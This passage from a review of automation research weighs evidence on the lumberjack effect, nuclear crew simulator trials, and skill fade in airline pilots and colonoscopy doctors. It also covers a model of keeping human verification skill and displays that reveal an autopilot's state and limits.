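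The routine benefit is well supported, but the evidence for the costs is weaker. Five of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found that it fell as automation rose, three found practically no trend, and one tended in the opposite direction. The tests were also one-sided. On two-sided tests, which allow for an effect in either direction, p would be about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The workload result is weaker than its reported p of 0.056 suggests, because the t value printed beside it, −1.284 for 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11.

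Ranking by significance also discards the size of each effect. Suppose two laboratories each compare two degrees of automation, and both find that people take ten seconds longer to recover from losing the higher one. The laboratory with 100 participants gets a significant result, which counts as a tau of −1, while the one with eight participants probably doesn't, so its result counts as 0. The average gives both experiments the same weight, and a designer can't use it to estimate how many more seconds or errors to expect. The awareness figure also mixes direct questions about the situation with errors such as following wrong advice, which can have causes other than poor awareness.

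### Analysing information and choosing an action

Onnasch and colleagues also proposed that the drawbacks of automation increase when it goes from analysing information to selecting an action. If an aid only tells a pilot which aircraft is a threat, the pilot still has to think about altitude, speed and other traffic to work out a manoeuvre. If the aid announces "climb", the pilot can skip that thinking and won't have it to draw on when the aid stops. People also tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given.

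Six of the experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Although large, the second figure comes from only two of the six experiments. Onnasch and Manzey were co-authors of both, and one was the space-capsule experiment with the faulty diagnoses. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis, but it needs support from other laboratories. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 result would put the harm one stage later, where the machine carries out the action.

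The meta-analysis counts against the idea that a medium degree of automation is best. Each increase, even from a low level, seemed to bring some gain in routine work and some added risk when the automation failed. If return-to-manual performance is a serious concern, Onnasch and colleagues advise designers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

### A test with licensed nuclear crews

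Students who have just learned a task may depend on an aid in ways that professionals don't. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They found little in these four experiments to support a general prediction about complex work.

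Three of the four studies were unlikely to provide that evidence. As Endsley has noted, one had six participants and another had three at each level of automation, and in both the trend was toward worse performance with more automation (p = 0.16 and 0.07). The third tested 20 air traffic controllers, who did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one (p = 0.14). None of these trends is convincing alone, but they don't contradict the lumberjack effect. The fourth, the icing experiment, is fairly direct evidence that wrong advice harms professionals' performance, because pilots did worse with it than with no advice. The meta-analysis didn't count this result under return-to-manual performance because the aid was wrong rather than absent.

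Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. A computerised system helped them carry out written procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual work.

Each crew began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to notice this and close a separate block valve in the same line. Later in the scenario, a plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown triggered the relief system again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly or the reactor would lose coolant.

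The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews dealt with the valve, or their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in the awareness scores.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation") that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation, because a valve in the plant had failed while the procedure system kept working. A more automated aid may well help a crew more as long as it works. For a proper test, the procedure system should have become unavailable or told the crew to take a wrong step.

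The critics are right that the fault began in the plant, but their objection is less decisive than it sounds. Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the stuck valve also halted the automated procedure, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The automation had therefore reached a limit, and the crew had to find the solution without it. Endsley, who agrees with most of the criticisms, accepts that many real failures are like this. However, the crews never faced automation that gave wrong advice or stopped without an apparent cause, which is when depending on it should do the most damage.

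The experiment also had no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues say it therefore couldn't test a trade-off, which requires both a gain and a loss. That is true of the trade-off as a whole, but the predicted loss should have appeared whether or not anyone measured the gain. However, a 2018 table by Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment's performance result under routine performance and left the return-to-manual column empty. If the researchers themselves could classify the result either way, it is an uncertain test of what happens when automation fails.

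Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes a 2002 study that measured both routine and failure performance at a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, while the degree of automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

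The awareness result has the weakest support. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. They also object that the ratings came at the end, when a crew that had been confused for ten minutes might have worked everything out. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that nobody has a well-validated measure of awareness for this kind of work, and that the meta-analysis also used loose criteria for what it counted. Both points are fair, but the importance ratings still don't measure what the crew knew when a fault occurred.

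The experiment may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference, since eight crews worked at all four degrees of automation. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusions and added data from two more scenarios. They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The degree of automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This answers much of the objection about sample size, although the analysis could still have missed a small effect.

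The operators were less comfortable with high automation than their performance suggests. As the degree of automation rose, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty staying in the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may have found the system unfamiliar. People are often poor judges of how well they are doing, so the ratings can't replace a measured loss of performance, but they are a reason to test the same crews on a harder failure.

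### What the dispute leaves standing

Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that when trained crews use a procedure aid and the fault is in the plant, designers can't assume that more automation will make the crews worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues have shown that the experiment provides little evidence about aids that mislead their users or become unavailable. Their conclusion that the lumberjack effect remains an open question in complex work seems more accurate than the claim that the effect is of little use to designers.

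Endsley would draw a stronger conclusion, because real accidents involve experienced operators in complex systems. In a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, Endsley classified 58% as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. Professionals therefore do lose track of automated systems, but the list can't show that they do so more often with more automation, because it has no comparison group of similar flights with less automation and leaves out the failures that crews handled well.

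Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that there may be no single way to rank conditions in a power station with hundreds of automatic devices from less to more automated, and the lumberjack effect depends on such a ranking. This argument is harder to answer with a better experiment. They reanalysed a 1998 simulator study in which plant experts had classified scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to confirm the classification by counting how many automatic controllers, protections and programs were active and for how long, but different reasonable formulas gave different rankings and could justify almost any classification. The problem does not arise in a laboratory task, where the experimenter decides what "more automation" means.

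In a 2009 experiment, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers used performance data and expert review to identify 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop. After examining these in detail, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The experiment had no condition with less automation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the degree of automation, but it does show that high automation need not leave professionals helpless when something fails.

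In railway signalling, Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But a disrupted train service is not a loss of automation, so this result is open to the same objection as the nuclear one. Jamieson and Skraaning have begun simulator studies of failures that arise from how automation and plant interact. An experiment in which the aid gives licensed crews a wrong step, at several degrees of automation, would settle more than further argument about the 2002 data.

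### Predicting who will cope

At the same degree of automation, people differ in how well they cope with its loss, and the same person may cope well at one time and badly an hour later. If an operator's state predicted how well they would cope, a system could reduce the automation or reschedule other work before a failure.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024, first published online in 2022) tested the idea in simulated air traffic control in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*. Automation detected and resolved most conflicts between aircraft, and 102 students had to catch the ones it missed. They regularly rated their workload, their fatigue and their trust in the automation. Participants responded more slowly to the next failure when their trust had risen above their own average, except for those who trusted the automation less than most participants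 did. Participants who were less tired than average responded faster after their fatigue rose. Workload ratings did not predict how participants performed when the automation failed.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, added a lower degree of automation. It divided 204 students into two equal groups. For one group, automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close and, if so, move one. For the other group, automation resolved the conflicts. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

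Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the lower degree to resolve conflicts that the automation missed. The effect size was 0.46, so the average student in the higher-automation group was slower than roughly 68% of the other group. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, and the required separation was 5 nautical miles. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

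This supports the lumberjack effect across the proposed boundary between analysis and action, at least for students. The cause is less certain because the researchers didn't measure situation awareness, and the students with less automation had been judging and resolving conflicts throughout, so they were also better practised when a failure came.

A slower recovery also does not prove that the lower degree is the better design. If the higher degree saves g seconds on each conflict it handles and misses one conflict in five, as it did here, it saves time overall when 0.8·g > 0.2·12.1, or when g is more than about 3 seconds. If it missed one in a thousand, a saving of about a hundredth of a second would be enough. But total time is a poor measure when a few seconds could decide whether two aircraft collide. A designer has to compare the accidents that automation prevents in routine work with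 those that a slow recovery would cause, which are much harder to estimate.

The predictions from the first study did not hold in the second. With the two groups combined, students had 1.75 times lower odds of resolving a missed conflict when their workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale. A student who normally resolves 80% of these conflicts would then resolve about 70%. The odds were 1.40 times lower with a one-point rise in fatigue and 1.36 times higher with a one-point rise in trust. In the first study, by contrast, rising trust was associated with slower responses.

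Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may sometimes mean that people have learned when the automation is likely to be right. That could explain the new result, but it would also make trust a poor warning signal, because the same rating could reflect good understanding or complacency. Each study also tested several states against two measures of performance, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. The finding that high workload precedes missed conflicts is plausible, since a busy person has less attention to spare, but the first study didn't find it. Systems should not yet change the division of work based on these ratings.

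A person's skill at the manual task may predict how well they handle an automation failure more consistently than their state does. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) separately tested how well participants could judge by eye whether two aircraft would conflict. Participants who did better on this test intervened faster and more accurately when the automation later failed, although much of the difference between people remained unexplained.

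## How unaided skill fades and what it costs to keep

In the air traffic experiments, people who judged conflicts well by eye also coped better when the automation missed one. Airline pilots and plant operators may have learned the manual task decades ago and left most of it to automation since. Bainbridge expected their skill to fade with disuse, and researchers have tried to measure how much remains.

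Faded skill is easy to confuse with lost situation awareness because both lead to a slow or wrong response. A pilot who has lost track of the flight can often catch up within minutes by reading the instruments or asking a colleague, but only practice restores a faded skill, and an emergency leaves no time for that. One way to tell them apart is to brief people fully before they take over. If they still do badly, lost awareness probably wasn't the problem. An afternoon's experiment can reveal lost awareness but hardly any loss of skill, so the evidence on skill has to come mainly from people who have worked with automation for months or years.

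### What airline pilots remember

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had lost much more of their ability to recall procedures, picture where the aircraft was and do mental calculations.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. In a simulator, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours flew on autopilot, by hand with the flight director's guidance, and by hand with only the basic instruments. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned the autopilot off to stay in practice, but only two turned the flight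 director off as well.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 10 of 96 occasions when flying by hand and on 1 of 48 on autopilot, which was not a significant difference. They had more trouble in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 14 of 64 occasions when flying by hand. Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but largely intact. With only 16 pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

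The pilots did worse at the mental tasks that automation normally handles. A flight management computer stores the route, follows it and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The researchers took it away and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them practised. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more in identifying the point where they had to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots evidently still knew how to use the equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next.

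The researchers also made instruments fail, after disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. In one failure, every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong, a problem similar to the loss of reliable airspeed on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose when it first sounded, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better, perhaps because that training repeats a few familiar failures.

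About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skill if they follow along while the automation navigates, and lose it otherwise. But daydreaming in the simulator may also make a pilot lose track of the flight at that moment, which would be a loss of awareness rather than skill.

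The experiment shows that these experienced pilots were weak at certain tasks, but it doesn't show how much their skills had declined, because nobody had tested them years earlier. It was also harder than an ordinary flight in one respect, because the other pilot was working with the researchers and didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

### Recent practice and total experience

Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, while short-haul pilots make many more. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used this difference to study the effect of practice. They randomly selected 126 airline pilots, divided about equally among short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, and had each fly an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments to follow the radio beams that mark the correct path to the runway.

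Long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice was a better predictor of accuracy than total flight experience, experience on the aircraft type, or time since flight school. A captain with 15,000 hours who has hardly flown by hand this year may therefore fly an approach less precisely than a much less experienced colleague who flew by hand last week.

This result is compatible with the finding that hand-flying skills last, because the two experiments measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged all deviations, including small ones. A pilot can become less precise without ever straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude. The loss may still matter in turbulence or with a damaged aircraft, when there is less margin for error. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that when 30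 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, their performance was below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

Pilots on both fleets in *Flying the Needles* fly automated aircraft and differ mainly in how often they take off and land. The study is therefore better evidence that practice preserves skill than that automation erodes it, which is the claim in its subtitle. The researchers also did not assign pilots to fleets at random, so long-haul pilots may differ in other ways, such as age or the aircraft they fly. The researchers propose extra manual training for long-haul crews, or letting pilots alternate between long and short flights. Both remedies follow from the practice explanation.

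### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

None of these airline studies tested pilots before and after they began using automation. The closest measurement of that kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

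Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. After the introduction, the AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before and the three months after:

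| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

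The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more often male, which tends to raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not for every other way that patients from a waiting list might differ. They also had no record of how long the doctors looked while withdrawing the camera. If busier doctors looked for less time, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

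The detection rate with the AI on is also hard to explain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their own skill may have fallen enough to cancel the benefit of the AI, or something else may have lowered detection throughout the second period, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill AI had already weakened. Zhou thinks that idea is hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

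A change of habit is a more plausible explanation for the whole drop than disuse. These doctors still did 47% of their examinations unaided, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months. In an eye-tracking experiment that the researchers cite, doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor could carry that habit into examinations without AI. A habit might be quicker to correct than a lost skill, but the researchers did not test this.

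A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. It tracked the doctors with cumulative sums, which are running totals of how far results are above or below an expected level and show gradual drift sooner than yearly averages do. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

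This is reassuring but not conclusive. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system among its researchers. The doctors at the Japanese centre, like the Polish doctors, also kept doing many examinations without AI. Neither study therefore shows what happens to doctors who use AI for every patient and then lose it, which is closer to the position of a crew whose automation almost never fails.

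The detection rate may also be a poor measure of what patients need. A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In Poland, by contrast, doctors working unaided found practically the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before and after AI arrived. A doctor's detection rate could therefore fall without the doctor missing more dangerous growths, or stay the same while the doctor misses more of them.

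The Polish researchers have since described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials. If a trial confirmed the decline, hospitals would have to decide how much unaided practice to keep.

### Losing an AI assistant after ten minutes

Randomised trials avoid the problem of changing patients, but so far they have tested much shorter exposures. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that could give them the answers, and the others worked alone. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. Participants who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had never had it.

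Much of that gap may come from how the researchers selected people for the analysis. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. This test and an attention check removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with the chatbot, so the chatbot group probably kept more of its weak participants.

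In a second experiment, also on fractions, the researchers selected people with a short test before anyone received help. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the chatbot answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped more questions. The difference in skipping wasn't significant in the second experiment.

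How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with. But the two groups had done about equally well on the first test, so a large difference in ability is unlikely.

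Little of this applies directly to a trained crew. The participants had no stake in the outcome of the task, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. A pilot can't skip the task when the autopilot fails. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments measured a quick change in effort and a few missed chances to practise, not the loss of skill over months. The results are probably more relevant to trainees, because someone who learns a task with an aid that supplies the answers may never acquire the skill that experienced operators risk losing.

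### Why a better checker can reduce human skill

An organisation can keep its people in practice, but only by accepting slower work or providing simulator time or training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of that choice. In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, but the checker occasionally stops working and the people must find the errors alone.

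The model treats every source of evidence as adding to a single total. In its units:

d′² = 0.25 + K + C

Here d′ measures how well the people and the checker together can tell faulty work from sound work. The 0.25 is what people without special training contribute, K is the skill that practice and training add, and C is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, the chance of detecting an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

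Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. If K is 0.48, the formula gives a detection rate of about 53% with a weak checker (C = 2.25), and another unit of skill raises it to 64%. With an excellent checker (C = 16), the rate is already 99.3%, and another unit of skill adds only 0.2 percentage points. While the checker works, training therefore improves detection about 50 times as much with the weak checker as with the excellent one. A better checker gives the organisation less reason to train its people, although they will need that skill when the checker fails.

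Gan and Gan then let organisations with three different checkers choose how much practice and training to pay for. Skill fades by 15% per period, and each organisation minimises the cost of maintaining it plus the expected harm from missed errors. After a long spell without a failure, they end up here:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
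|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker deliberately keeps no routine practice, even though it bears all of the harm from its errors and foresees that skill will fade. Averaged over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. When the checker fails, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects only 23% of errors when the checker first fails.

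The last column makes the loss look more recoverable than it would be for a crew. The model's organisations start retraining as soon as the checker fails and have several periods to catch up. Pilots who lose their automation in flight must rely on the skill they already have, so the figure at the start of the failure is the one that matters for them.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and the model depends on human skill and the checker substituting for each other. A skilled person may instead get more out of a checker, for instance by recognising when its output makes no sense, so a better checker could make skill more valuable. The formula itself implies this under a stricter limit on false alarms, over a range where detection is below one half. The model also leaves out automation bias by assuming that people always make full use of both the checker's evidence and their own.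 It does show that skill can decline even if nobody becomes complacent, because letting it fade can be the policy with the lowest average cost.

An organisation that finds this unacceptable can require a minimum detection rate during a failure. In the illustration, a minimum of 50% would cost the organisation with the best checker about 15% more than its cheapest policy. The organisation could also accept more false alarms while the failure lasts. If it let the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, its people would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%, but they would also hold up four times as much sound work. That may suit an inspection team, which can set doubtful work aside, but a pilot can't postpone a landing in the same way.

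### How large a reserve has to be

Training takes time to work, so an organisation that starts training only after a failure needs a reserve of skill to cover the delay. Gan and Gan calculate the size of this reserve with a simple example. Suppose people need a skill level of 1 to do the job unaided, skill fades by 10% per period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they are below the requirement from the second period onwards.

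To stay at or above 1 until the training takes effect, they have to start at:

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The exponent is 3, although the delay is four periods, because people make the first decision at the moment of failure, before any skill has faded. They have to cover four decisions, and their skill fades three times between the first and the fourth, from 1.372 to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.000. By the fifth decision, the new training has begun to help. In general, if the delay is L periods and a share q of skill survives each period, the starting level has to be the requirement divided by q^(L − 1).

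The reserve needed grows quickly with the delay. If the delay were eight periods instead of four, the starting level would have to be about 2.09, more than twice the requirement. Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If courses begun earlier add 0.1 in every period, they replace exactly what fades from a level of 1, and no extra reserve is necessary. Steady practice can therefore replace a large reserve, but retraining people after the automation fails can't protect the decisions they make in the meantime.

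The calculation assumes that people do not improve by working unaided during the failure. In a control room that loses an aid for weeks, they probably would improve, and the reserve could be smaller. In a cockpit, the failure ends long before practice could help, so the crew needs to meet the requirement on every flight.

### What practice rules count

Regulators already require some practice. Casner and colleagues note that US rules let a private pilot who has not flown for almost two years fly by visual reference without passengers, but the limit is six months under the more demanding instrument rules. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.

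Reactor operators face stricter rules. According to Gan and Gan, US operators must be on duty for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to normal duty. Every licence holder also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.

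Both regimes count activity, which is only a rough guide to skill. A pilot could make three takeoffs and landings with well under an hour of hand-flying, and the count does not measure whether that pilot can navigate without a map display or recognise a false airspeed reading, the skills in which Casner's pilots were weakest. An operator can likewise spend seven shifts watching a plant that runs automatically. The annual test in the reactor rules measures skill more directly, but passing a rehearsed exercise is weaker evidence that an operator could handle a failure nobody has rehearsed.

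In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more hand-flying in normal operations and training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no process for ensuring that they stayed proficient.

Gan and Gan would keep the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. But they would base the minimum on how well people need to perform, not on hours. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal for hospitals. They want doctors to have scheduled periods with the AI off, and hospitals to record performance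 with and without AI separately, so that good results with it can't hide a decline without it.

Measuring skill this way takes many cases. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items would measure d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. In their illustration, the organisation with the intermediate checker would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice, too little for such a test to detect reliably. A pilot who faces three or four simulated failures a year provides far less information. An airline could pool the results of all its pilots, which might show that a skill was fading across the fleet but not which pilots had lost it.

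## Displays and alerts that show the automation's state and limits

A pilot whose manual skills have faded will cope better if the loss of automation doesn't also come as a surprise. Suppose an autopilot is flying an aircraft through cloud while ice builds up on the right wing. The ice reduces that wing's lift, and the autopilot holds the wing up with more and more roll control. Before the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilot needs to know five things:

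| What the pilot needs to know | In this invented example |
|---|---|
| The current mode | The autopilot is holding altitude and heading |
| What the automation will do next | It will start to descend in six minutes |
| How much it is compensating | It is applying 8 units of left roll control, up from 2 units ten minutes ago |
| How near it is to its limits | It can apply 10 units at most |
| What will remain if it stops | The autothrust will stay on, but the pilot will have to hold the wing up |

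The US rule on flight guidance requires displays of the current mode and armed modes, so it covers the first row and part of the second.

### How crews lose track of the automation

Pilots of the automated airliners of the 1990s often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and how they had got into a particular mode. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to explain this confusion. In an automation surprise, the aircraft does something the crew didn't expect, or doesn't do something they did. The misunderstanding starts earlier, for instance when a pilot enters a command that has a different effect in the current mode, or when the system changes mode by itself. From then on the crew is wrong about what the automation will do, but the aircraft is still flying normally.

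Automation is most likely to surprise a crew when it acts without having just been given a command, the crew does not fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing. Airlines could not easily fill the gaps in pilots' understanding. Training managers said they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

Crews usually discovered the mistake from the aircraft's movements rather than the displays, which left them less time to correct it. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute and should level off at 5,000 feet, but the autopilot is in a mode that will continue the descent. A pilot who notices the wrong mode at 6,000 feet has 40 seconds to correct it, while one who notices only when the altimeter passes 4,700 feet is already 300 feet too low.

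The main flight display showed the automation's mode the whole time as a short label, but one pilot told the researchers that changes could sneak in "unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish between the presence of data and its observability, meaning how easily a person can understand what the data means. They report that telling pilots to watch the labels more closely or call out each change generally didn't work.

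### Trouble that the automation hides

In the icing example, the autopilot's roll control is increasing by 0.6 units per minute. At that rate it will reach the limit in a little over three minutes, before the planned descent. Until then the wings stay level and the heading correct, so a pilot who watches only these gets no warning. When the autopilot disconnects, the aircraft rolls to the right, and the pilot has to apply all 10 units while working out what happened. An autopilot can hide a fuel imbalance in the same way.

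Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control, and they cite icing and engine trouble as causes in several incidents and accidents. A human co-pilot would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting hard to control, or the captain would have seen the co-pilot's effort, but an autopilot that compensates silently gives the captain neither cue.

Bainbridge warned of the same problem in industrial plants. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve wider, and only the valve position reveals the leak. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this kind of camouflage among the systemic failures of automation. Others on the list are entering hidden modes and working outside design limits without detecting it. The last is the hardest to display because the automation produces no signal that could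 be shown.

### What transparency adds

Most human factors researchers use "transparency" to mean showing the automation's aims, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. In the icing example, a transparent display might show that the autopilot is set to hold the aircraft's heading, that it is adding roll control because the right wing is losing lift, and that it will reach its limit in about three minutes. It would also show that this estimate assumes a constant rate of icing.

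Engineers in some other fields use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite, technology that works so smoothly that users never notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the two meanings "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". They use MCAS, the trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX, to show how much the choice matters. Boeing considered a light that would have warned pilots of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator for another trim system. It also asked the regulator to let it leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual.

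They don't conclude that crews should see everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without giving the driver an explanation, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A reasonable test for whether a function can stay hidden is whether the operator would have to do anything if it went wrong. By that test, MCAS should not have been hidden, because one faulty sensor could activate it and only the pilots could counter it.

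The best evidence from professional crews comes from three experiments in a full-scope nuclear simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, licensed crews performed better when displays showed what interlocks, controllers, protections and other automatic devices were doing throughout the plant. In the third, automation carried out written procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear. One possible explanation is that crews could not otherwise have seen what the small devices were doing, whereas a crew that knows the procedure can already guess what the automation is doing.

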